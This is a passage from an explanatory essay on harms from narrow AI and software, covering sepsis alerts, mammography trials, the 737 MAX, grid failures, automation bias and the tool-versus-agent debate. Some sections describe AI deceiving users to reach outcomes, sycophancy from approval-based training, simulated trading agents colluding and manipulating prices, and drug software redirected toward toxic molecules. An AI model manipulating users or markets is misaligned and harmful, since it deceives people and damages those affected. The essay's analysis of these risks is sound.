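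Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it with their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

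These figures exclude the 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, in which the patient met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the original. Neither test measured how many patients lived or died because of the alerts. Doctors can recognize sepsis without an alert, so a patient isn't necessarily harmed when the model misses a case.

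### A trial that found a benefit

Swedish researchers tested AI for breast screening in a randomized trial called MASAI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1–9 and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

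*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes later results, in which the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, radiologists did 44% less reading with AI, and false positives did not rise significantly. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused illness. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are a better test because they include tumours that readers missed. They were 12% less common with AI. The reduction was not statistically significant, but it met the trial's aim of showing that interval cancers did not become more common.

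This trial provides much stronger evidence than either Epic study, because it randomly assigned which women's mammograms the software scored and followed what happened to the women. A person also looked at every image. But the trial used version 1.7 of the software, and version 2.1 gives different scores. In principle, a supplier could use a single update to replace a well-tested model at many clinics with a version that no trial has examined.

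### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air was too steep. MCAS used no machine learning and only followed a fixed rule, so it was about as narrow and non-agentic as software can be.

The original MCAS read this angle from one of the aircraft's two sensors and didn't compare it with the other. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but the program then waited five seconds and did it again. On 29 October 2018, this happened more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610 before the aircraft crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people. A similar sequence on 10 March 2019 ended in the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed another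 157 people and brought the total to 346.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and correct it, but had left MCAS out of their manuals. Pilots on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moved the tail, showing that pilots could regain control. But the crews of the two fatal flights were also dealing with false speed and altitude readings and several alarms. Investigators found faults in maintenance, crew response and official oversight as well as in the software.

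Each crash killed far more people than the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53, so a narrow system that does not plan can contribute to harm above that threshold in a single incident. The crashes are little evidence of how often learned models fail, but a learned model with one input, the ability to repeat its action and no effective limit could produce the same sequence.

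Hundreds of aircraft had the same flaw, but they didn't all crash at the same time because a crash also required a faulty sensor on that aircraft. The months between the accidents gave Boeing and regulators time to act. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide only after the second crash. The revised program compares both sensors, acts only once for each steep-angle event, and can't push the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up.

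A faulty software update can make many systems fail at almost the same time. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, causing airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to postpone operations. This wasn't an AI failure, but AI suppliers also update their products remotely.

### Power grids

Grid companies use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, to find damaged equipment in photographs, and to advise control room operators. Older automation still handles most tasks that must happen in fractions of a second, such as disconnecting a faulty line.

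In April 2024 the US Department of Energy listed four types of risk from AI in energy infrastructure: unintentional failures, attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI, and tampering with the software supply chain. Unintentional failures include poor predictions in conditions unlike the training data, such as a record heatwave, when a wrong forecast of demand would be most dangerous. Guidelines from the Department of Homeland Security that month covered similar risks.

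No published investigation of a major blackout appears to have traced it to a machine-learning system. European investigators attributed the Iberian blackout of April 2025, which cut power to most of Spain and Portugal, to a chain of excessive voltages and disconnections. The absence of cases is reassuring about current uses, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if learned models controlled the grid directly.

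Simpler software has contributed to serious failures on power grids. On 14 August 2003, a bug silenced the alarm system in an Ohio control room. Operators did not realize for over an hour that the alarms had stopped, and the failures of several power lines grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A later study estimated about 90 additional deaths in New York City alone. The alarm failure was one of several causes, which also included overgrown trees.

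In August 2016, a California wildfire disturbed transmission lines, and many electronic converters at solar farms misread the brief distortion as a large drop in the grid's frequency. Their settings made them disconnect almost at once. About 1,200 megawatts of solar power went offline, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the frequency error caused more than half of that loss. No blackout followed, but the loss would have been larger if more solar farms had used the same settings. A single event triggered the faulty rule at all these farms, whereas on the 737 MAX, a broken sensor triggered the fault on one plane at a time.

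### Automation bias

Human review is the usual safeguard for such systems. It works best if the reviewer is good at noticing the machine's errors. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The Ohio operators made the second kind of mistake when they took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

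In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

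If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer independently catches 80% of its errors, 1% of final answers are wrong. If automation bias leads the reviewer to catch only 20%, 4% are wrong. The reviewer's errors have become correlated with the model's, which makes a second check less useful, whether a person or another model does it. When one product gives the same wrong advice at hundreds of sites, reviewers at all of them are likely to miss many of the same cases.

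The doctors in the health-score study also corrected only a small part of the bias. They could decide whether to enrol many of the patients the algorithm flagged, and 19.2% of those who entered the programme were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the sickest within each band would have made it 26.9%. Automation bias may not fully explain this, because administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

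When three-quarters or more of sepsis alerts are wrong, busy staff learn to dismiss them, including some that are right. Knight Capital's staff generally didn't read the automatic emails that could have warned them of its trading error. A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold, but then the model misses more patients with sepsis, and staff who trust it may be reassured when no alert appears.

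One remedy is for people to judge each case before they see the software's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing that result. If the software's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the software from influencing the first two readings, but both radiologists still have to read every mammogram. Several countries have too few radiologists to sustain double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. That shortage is a large part of the reason for using AI.

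## Whether a system without agency can still be catastrophic

A sepsis score has no effect until a nurse or doctor acts on it. Some writers on AI safety have argued that having software advise and a person act would remove much of the danger even from AI far more capable than any hospital's. Others reply that advice can be dangerous too, and that companies will soon want software that acts on its own. The debate began over hypothetical superhuman machines, but both sides used route planners and trading programs as examples.

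### Karnofsky's case for tools

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The group wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals that would be safe for people, and Karnofsky thought it had neglected the option of building an AI with no goals.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints Karnofsky's comparison of two kinds of program, a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then shows a person that action, its likely results and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which may score routes badly but has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get the driver to go anywhere.

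He thought programmers could run almost any software as a tool by changing the second step. IBM's Watson, which answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with a score for each. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it and leave the decision to a person.

Karnofsky was mainly trying to rule out deception and unwanted action by a system pursuing a goal. That would be an enormous gain for a superhuman general AI, but a much smaller one for a route planner, which was never likely to deceive anyone. He accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, and narrow systems have done most of their documented harm through errors of roughly that kind. The health score that understated Black patients' illness was a tool in his sense, since it only displayed a prediction.

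He also describes a single user who can reject the output. In the discussion that followed, one commenter imagined a program that advises schoolchildren on careers. It would be fairly harmless if one child used it. If every child used it, it could send so many into medicine that medical training lost much of its value, even though each child was free to ignore the advice. The program would then have to choose which children to steer elsewhere.

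### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued that "just make suggestions" is simple to say in English but very hard to write as a program. He wrote that a general-purpose tool would need four difficult parts: a way to work out what the user wants, a model of the world, a method of searching for plans, and a way to explain the plans it finds. An agent would need most of the same parts, and they could go wrong in most of the same ways.

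He borrows an example from another commenter to show how explanation could go wrong even when a program only displays text. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will soon die whatever happens. The patient loses hope and dies, so the prediction was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. If the builders instead scored the program on how good the outcome was, it might give false answers that led people to do what it rated as good.

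The example depends on a program that predicts how the user will react and uses that prediction to choose an answer. This danger mostly doesn't apply to a route planner, which scores roads and doesn't predict how the driver will react. It does apply to some other narrow systems, such as a video recommender trained to increase viewing time, which is scored only on people's reactions.

A mild real example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter users excessively. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT is a general system, but the flattery required no planning and no action beyond displaying text. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool's display to mislead people, but training a system on users' approval is one such reason.

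Yudkowsky also pointed out that a planner's output depends on its search method as well as its objective. Google Maps can't check every possible route. A common shortcut, weighted A* search, explores promising roads first and guarantees only that the result is within a known factor of the best. With a factor of 1.2, it might return a 60-minute route when a 50-minute one exists, which a driver can tolerate. In a general planner with no such guarantee, a search method that nobody chose for the purpose could determine which of many very different plans the user sees.

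His other worry was that people couldn't check the answers. The full explanation for a chess computer's recommended move is a tree of billions of positions. He also gave the example of a machine that proposes a protein to cure cancer, where people couldn't verify that the protein would fold as predicted. AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, has since shown that this problem can be manageable. Nobody can follow its reasoning in full, but it gives a confidence score with each prediction, and laboratories can check the prediction by measuring the protein's shape. Explanation matters less when people can test the answer. Hospital risk scores are harder to test, because a hospital rarely finds out whether a patient it passed over would have benefited from extra care.

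So his reply has held up fairly well for systems whose training depends on how people respond, and less well for scientific tools whose answers a laboratory can check. He was also right about most existing software. Cars apply stability control and factory robots move without waiting for human approval, and high-frequency trading programs place orders in microseconds.

### Why companies turn tools into agents

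Even if tools were perfectly safe, people might not keep using them as tools. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect this. (Gwern is a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI and statistics.)

One reason is that agents earn more. If a person takes up a share h of the time a process needs, then removing that person makes the process faster by a factor of at most

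1 / (1 − h)

If a person accounts for half of the time a process takes (h = 50%), removing that person makes the process twice as fast. Suppose a program finds a trade in 2 milliseconds and a trader takes 2 seconds to approve it. The trader accounts for 99.9% of the time, so a rival firm with no approval step can act about 1,000 times faster. But if a patient waits three weeks for a scan and its result, and a radiologist spends five minutes on the image, removing the radiologist saves almost no time, though it may save money. A fund that holds shares for years would also gain nothing from saving the trader's two seconds. The pressure to remove people should therefore be much stronger in some industries than in others.

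Gwern thinks the Knight Capital disaster fits this argument, because a fast-trading firm can't involve many people in its trading decisions, and those people struggle to intervene when something breaks. This is only partly convincing, because Knight's engineers had time to intervene and made the malfunction worse. A loss limit connected to the order system would have helped more than slower trading.

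People can also become the weaker part of a human-computer team. In "advanced chess", where players consult a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later the program chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, from about 2007 players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A human check stops being a safeguard once the person introduces more errors than they remove, and automation bias makes that more likely.

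Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. A program that predicts which chemicals will work as drugs learns from whatever tests people choose to run. If it can choose the next test itself, it can pick the chemical it is least sure about and learn more from each experiment. He also gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose just to communicate, so it can copy a tool whenever acting wouldn't help. He notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does help.

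The proof is about the best possible system, but a hospital has to choose among the systems on sale. An agent that is still learning must also try actions that turn out badly, which is harmless in a simulation but can harm patients on a ward. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, and in medicine they seem to have done so. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and most of them give their results to a clinician. One exception, authorized in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images.

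Software development has gone the way he predicted. In 2021 GitHub's Copilot suggested lines of code for a programmer to accept or reject. By 2025 several companies were selling coding agents that edit files, run programs and correct their own errors. In transport, both kinds of product are still in use. Alphabet owns Google Maps, which gives drivers directions, and Waymo, which operates driverless cars.

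A user may not notice when a tool becomes more agentic. Gwern mentions that YouTube moved from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, which treats each recommendation as an action and learns from its results, but viewers still saw a list of videos. He also argues that route planners have never been as passive as they look, since a planner is pointless unless people act on its advice.

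In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, questioned an assumption behind much of this debate, that very capable AI would resemble a single mind pursuing a goal. He proposed that many specialized services could together do what people expect from a general agent. If he is right, the pressures Gwern describes could turn some of the services into agents without producing one agent in overall control. Narrow systems could still fail together, as the programs that traded with one another did in the Flash Crash.

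### Kosoy's argument about trading

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, argued that algorithmic trading is a central example of AI risk. The usual example is the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its objective gives it no reason to stop. Kosoy wanted a realistic replacement, and looked for an application that was likely to use the most advanced AI and was especially prone to failure. Her reasons for choosing trading were roughly these:

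- Trading is lucrative, and firms compete for many of the same profits, so no level of performance is good enough.
- Money, like paperclips, is an objective with no natural upper limit.
- Better trading rewards better models of technology, politics and human psychology, which would also help a system influence the world.
- Trading programs pay off long before they are generally intelligent, so a firm could scale one up past human ability without ever having decided to build such a thing.

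Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had already singled out finance for different reasons. In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, Wellman (2016) writes that finance is a critical part of the economy, that it is potentially fragile because so much depends on beliefs and on complex links between firms, and that AI is already widespread in it. An article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, reports that he also worries that trading systems will learn to manipulate markets. Wellman's reasons apply to fairly simple programs, and the disaster they suggest is a financial crisis. Kosoy's last two reasons matter most if a trading system becomes far more capable, and such a system would no longer be narrow.

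One reply to Kosoy was that high-frequency trading is too fast for large models, since each calculation takes time. That limit applies to the program that places the orders. A large model's speed hardly matters if it works in the background, setting the parameters of the fast program or eventually designing it. A search for agency in such a firm should therefore include the model that designs the trading program, since the program itself may be simple.

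The same commenter doubted that trading is the most profitable use of a very capable AI, because the best trades are made by starting a company around a world-changing product. A trading program can't do that until it can plan far beyond buying and selling. Slower trading also means competing with professional investors, who are among the better human forecasters. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. The fund's trading profits helped pay for advanced AI, as Kosoy's argument would suggest, but the result was a family of general language models, not a trading system that had become capable of more than trading.

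In a separate exchange, one participant couldn't see how a trading system could have an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. He thought this would require a system of almost unlimited intelligence and builders who badly misjudged what they had made, and he found both unlikely. The other participant, who wasn't predicting such a system, argued that commercial losses might give no warning of one, because a firm can protect itself by limiting how much money its AI controls. A fund with $10 billion that gave a program $200 million, with no borrowing, could lose at most 2% of its capital. The limit protects the fund, but it doesn't cap what other traders lose if the program disrupts the market, so the fund could have little financial reason to pay for more safety.

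Another commenter described a system that needs no intelligence of its own. Under Bitcoin's fixed rules, people called miners are paid to run computers that process transactions. The rules contain no plan to consume electricity or improve computer chips, but the payments led people to build specialized chips and huge data centres, and the network now uses as much electricity as some countries. Someone replied that the number of bitcoins is limited, so miners will eventually earn only transaction fees. Other cryptocurrencies needn't have that limit. Bitcoin is very different from AI, but it shows that a non-agentic system can have effects on a national scale by paying people to do the planning.

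Kosoy's argument is more convincing about incentives than about where a superhuman AI would first appear. Laboratories that deliberately build general models now seem much more likely to produce one than a trading desk.

### What the Bank of England has found

Finance is still a good place to test whether tools become agents, because speed is so valuable there and regulators are watching. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, warned that trading models given more autonomy might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that cause it. Hall had raised a similar concern in 2024 with his imagined trader. In October 2025 he said that no systemic risk from AI was yet visible.

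The committee was more worried the following spring. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says that financial firms increasingly intend to deploy advanced AI and that the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The committee asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets. It still judged that firms had not adopted AI in ways that created systemic risk, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning*. The same article reports that the top three cloud providers supply 73% of financial firms' AI infrastructure. An outage at one of them could therefore disable many firms' systems at once, whether or not those systems are agentic.

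The Bank of England has also been running simulations. AllMind's news summary *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* describes their focus as herding and sell-offs when markets are already under stress. Simulations can reveal a mechanism before it causes losses, but the results depend on how the Bank models traders, and firms keep their real strategies secret.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* (29 June 2026) that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and may now be growing faster still. She told central bankers to prepare for further surprises. These figures are for software tasks, so they don't show how quickly firms will let AI trade or make payments without approval. But at this pace,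 a reassuring survey of current use could soon be out of date.

Itay Goldstein, one of the economists whose simulated speculators learned to collude, wrote *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) for the same conference. He identifies the ability to act autonomously as the feature earlier technologies lacked. He reports that autonomous algorithms in his group's experiments found ways to manipulate prices as well as to collude. This gives some support to Wellman's worry, though only from simulated markets.

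An opinion piece from Advisor Perspectives (2026) cites research suggesting that AI traders might act more rationally than people, making markets more efficient and dangerous bubbles less likely. Such programs could keep buying when people panic and stop. But the high-frequency programs in the Flash Crash behaved much as they did on any other day, and this did not prevent the crash.

AI can also threaten financial stability without making any decisions. The Bank of England's November *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) lists repeated swings in investors' expectations about AI companies' earnings among the developments that had unsettled markets. If AI shares crashed because investors had overpaid for them, the damage would not depend on how agentic the companies' products were.

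As of these statements, the Bank has identified firms that intend to give AI more autonomy and simulations in which that goes badly, but no market crisis that an AI agent caused. Many of the agents firms are considering run on large language models, so a crisis caused by one of them would be better evidence about the risks of replacing narrow systems with general ones than about the risks of the narrow systems themselves.

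### When the output itself is dangerous

With Karnofsky's tool, a person decides what to do, which is a safeguard only if that person means well. Software that designs drugs or proteins is narrow and usually non-agentic. It proposes molecules, and scientists decide which to make. Someone else could use similar software to look for harmful molecules.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described a demonstration of this at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used AI to search for new medicines. Its software normally steered away from toxic molecules, but for a conference on the security implications of new technology, the researchers directed it towards them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as sufficiently toxic, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more poisonous.

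The software had no intent to harm anyone. The researchers changed its search target, and it worked as well as it had for medicines. Checking the software for deception or keeping a person in the loop would not have prevented the result, because the people in the loop had requested it.

But the result was a list of predictions. The researchers didn't make or test any of the molecules, so some may be harmless or impossible to produce. Someone who wanted to use such a list would still need materials, equipment and skilled people, and would have to produce and deliver a dangerous substance in quantity without being caught or killed. International controls cover many of the relevant chemicals. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained chemists, didn't need a new design when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, because it used a known nerve agent. The attack killed more than a dozen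 people and injured thousands, but problems with production and delivery kept the death toll far below what the cult had intended.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. If an attack requires both a design and everything that follows, its chance of success is

P = d × r

where d is the chance of obtaining a workable design and r is the chance of completing all the remaining steps. Suppose r is 1%. Software that raises d from 50% to 100% raises P from 0.5% to 1%. If a known poison would already serve the attacker's purpose, d is close to 100% without any software, and the software adds almost nothing. It adds more if it finds something much more harmful than existing weapons, or if other AI systems raise r by helping with the practical work.

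Biology is the more serious case because a pathogen, unlike a chemical, can spread after its release. In March 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that AI tools could design simple biological molecules, including toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. They also stressed that physically producing a design remained a major obstacle.

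Part of that assessment was soon out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked. The designs were based on a well-studied natural virus, and viruses that infect bacteria are harmless to people and may be useful as medicines, so this is still far from designing a new human pathogen. But it shows that the limits of design software can change within months. Expert scientists still had to build and test hundreds of genomes to find the few that worked.

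Suppliers of made-to-order DNA are one of the remaining barriers, because many of them screen orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that some screening software missed AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. Updated software then caught most, but not all, of them. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published by an expert panel in February 2026, concluded that it is difficult to judge how much practical barriers still hold back people who seek such weapons. It also described risks from general language models, which can explain laboratory work as well as supply information.

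Of the narrow systems considered so far, biological design tools have the clearest path to causing 10 million deaths, a toll that Bostrom and Cirkovic had no doubt would count as a global catastrophe. Route planners or sepsis scores would have to fail in a great many places to come close, whereas a pathogen could do it after a single release. Every step after the design is still conjecture, and the harm depends on a malicious or very careless person, so keeping the software non-agentic does almost nothing to prevent it.

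### Bengio's non-agentic scientist

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award and chaired that report, has revived the idea of AI without goals, this time for much more capable systems. In February 2025 he and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions without acting in it. Later that year he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Scientist AI would be general but not autonomous, which reverses the usual product strategy of keeping the task narrow and adding autonomy.

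The proposed system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions. It is supposed to keep several theories in play and weight each by its probability. For a proposed action a and data D, the chance of harm is then

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(theory | D) × P(harm | a, theory)

Suppose that one theory has a 95% probability of being true and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a 5% probability and implies a 40% chance. The weighted average is about 2.1%. A system that considered only the more likely theory would report 0.1%, about a twentieth of that. Bengio's group suggests using the weighted estimate as a guardrail on other AI systems, blocking any action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a set limit. The same calculation could in principle check a trading program or a grid controller, if it were fast enough.

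This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because Bengio's group specifies how the answers should be calculated, whereas Karnofsky described a tool mainly by what it would refrain from doing. The group would also train the system to treat a statement in its data as evidence that somebody made the statement, rather than as a fact or as behaviour to copy. This matters because language models trained only to predict text can imitate agents, as Gwern noticed with GPT-3, a 2020 model. Nobody has yet shown that the whole method works at the scale of the most capable AI, and the calculation above depends on which theories it includes. If it doesn't include the theory under which an action is disastrous, the average will be too low.

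Predictions can also change what they predict. When a route planner tells drivers that a road is clear, more of them take it and the road gets busier. A system rewarded for accuracy might favour predictions that come true because people believe them, so Bengio's group wants Scientist AI to answer as if its answer would have no influence. This removes the incentive, but it can make the answer less useful. A traffic forecast made this way would leave out the drivers who change their route because of it, so it would be little help if many drivers heard it.

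It might also be easy to turn Scientist AI into an agent. In 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, asked Karnofsky whether anyone could make a tool into an agent by adding a loop that queries it for the best action, carries out that action and repeats. Karnofsky thought this was probably, though not definitely, true. The loop could be a very short program, and the profits Gwern described give companies a reason to write it. Bengio's proposal would therefore need rules on how people use the system as well as a safe design.

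Those rules would also have to cover who may ask a Scientist AI questions. A system with enough knowledge of biology to help cure diseases would also contain a great deal of information about how to cause them, and an accurate answer could be more dangerous than a wrong one if it went to someone who would misuse it.

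## Whether narrow systems need values built in

Many of the harmful systems described so far did what their builders had specified. The health score predicted cost, and navigation apps found quick routes over dangerous hills. A natural response is that somebody should build the right values into such systems. People use "values" to mean at least four different things, though, and some are much harder to build than others.

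Suppose a company wants its route planner to be safer. It could change the objective so that the planner minimizes expected injuries instead of travel time. It could keep the objective and add a penalty for dangerous roads, so that the planner still uses them if they save enough time. It could add a hard constraint that excludes any road above a certain level of danger. Or it could try to build a planner that reasons about right and wrong to decide whether to send heavy traffic past a school.

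Setting objectives, penalties and constraints is ordinary engineering. The field of machine ethics studies moral reasoning by machines, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone should try to build machines that can do it.

### Ethics in the design or in the reasoning

Much of the debate uses a distinction that the philosopher Moor drew in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). He explained it again with everyday examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

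An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people, even a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security considerations built into its design. A cash machine, for example, checks that the customer has the money, hands out the right amount and often caps daily withdrawals, but nothing in it represents why theft is wrong. An explicit ethical agent would apply general principles to many kinds of situation and find a reasonable answer when those principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult does.

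A better objective, a penalty or a constraint can make a system an implicit ethical agent but not an explicit one. This distinction affects legal liability as well as engineering. If builders rely on known constraints, courts can in principle apply ordinary product liability law when one fails. It is much less clear who would be liable if the builders delegated the ethical decision to the machine.

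Moor thought that aiming only for implicit agents was "to be content with too little". He was thinking of armed drones near civilians, and of programs that might have to choose whom to help first when distributing aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina. He also accepted that people might be right to keep some ethical decisions for themselves, even if a machine could make them competently.

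### The case against moral machines

As van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing. Lives depend on it, but the operator decides what to do. Similarly, people train therapy dogs to be safe around care home residents, but don't expect the dogs to reason about ethics.

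Critics of building moral values into machines point out that people usually deal with a dangerous machine by adding a safety feature or limiting where it is used. For example, they put guards over lawn mower blades and keep chainsaws out of nurseries. The critics argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, "safe" is the accurate word, and "moral" may mislead buyers into believing that the machine cares about them.

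Some machine ethicists argue that complex systems will face situations their builders can't foresee, and will need moral competence to handle them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond that people can instead restrict where the systems operate. AlphaGo's designers may not know its next move, but this does no harm because it can only play Go.

They also doubt that machines could prevent their own misuse. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, and the car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. Whether the car should start depends on circumstances it can't detect, and ethical theories disagree even when the circumstances are clear. Without an agreed standard, nobody could test whether a machine's moral judgement was better than a person's. They therefore called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning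 skills. Other philosophers have objected to the moratorium, and some argue for continuing to develop such machines responsibly.

I think the case against building moral reasoning into narrow systems is strong, but the comparison with a lawn mower has gaps. A mower's guard works because the designers know where the blade is, but a route planner's designers may not think of a steep, blind hill until residents complain. AlphaGo's setting is also unusually easy to restrict. A trading program's task is about as narrow, but its orders affect people who have never heard of it.

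A planner that moves traffic from a freeway to side streets weighs the residents' peace and safety against drivers' time. This gives it a moral role, even if nobody meant to delegate one. That doesn't mean it needs moral reasoning, because people can make the judgement and write the result into the planner's objective or a constraint.

### Penalties and limits in a route planner

Researchers usually write a safety limit as a constrained optimization problem:

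maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the reward, C is the cost (a measure of hazard or damage, not necessarily money), d is the limit, and E means the average over many runs. The penalty form combines reward and cost in one quantity:

maximize E[R] − w × E[C]

The weight w is the amount of reward worth giving up to avoid one unit of cost.

Suppose a planner can choose among routes of 20, 23 and 30 minutes, with hazard scores of 4, 1 and 0. If the reward is minus the travel time, a planner using the penalty form picks the route with the lowest value of minutes + w × hazard.

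| Route | Hazard | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | w = 8 | Hard limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 4 | **22** | 28 | 52 | not allowed |
| 23 minutes | 1 | 23.5 | **25** | 31 | **fastest allowed** |
| 30 minutes | 0 | 30 | 30 | **30** | allowed |

The chosen route changes at penalty weights of 1 and 7. Any weight between them gives the same route as the hard limit, so a penalty and a limit can look interchangeable in testing.

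The two planners choose different routes when the options change. If roadworks close the 23-minute route, a planner with a weight of 2 switches to the most dangerous road, because 28 is less than 30. A planner with the hard limit takes the 30-minute route. But if that road closes too, the hard limit leaves the driver with no route, which in an evacuation could be worse than a hazardous one. A hard limit therefore needs a fallback rule for cases where no option satisfies it.

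The constrained problem above also limits only the average hazard. With a limit of 2, the planner could send a third of drivers along the 20-minute route and the rest along the 23-minute one. The average hazard would be exactly 2 and the average journey 22 minutes, but the drivers on the 20-minute route would face twice the limit. For harms as serious as a fatal crash, it is safer to limit the hazard of every trip.

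Neither a penalty nor a limit helps with a hazard that nobody listed. If the score covers collisions but not wildfires, a fire has zero weight no matter how large w is.

### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about how much damage such an omission can do. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The system maximizes a fixed proxy that covers only some of these attributes.

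They illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. True value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The starting point and path in this table are one possibility:

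| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True value rises at first, because the site began with very little revenue or engagement, and then falls below its starting level. The proxy rises throughout. A company that checked the results partway through would correctly conclude that the system had helped so far.

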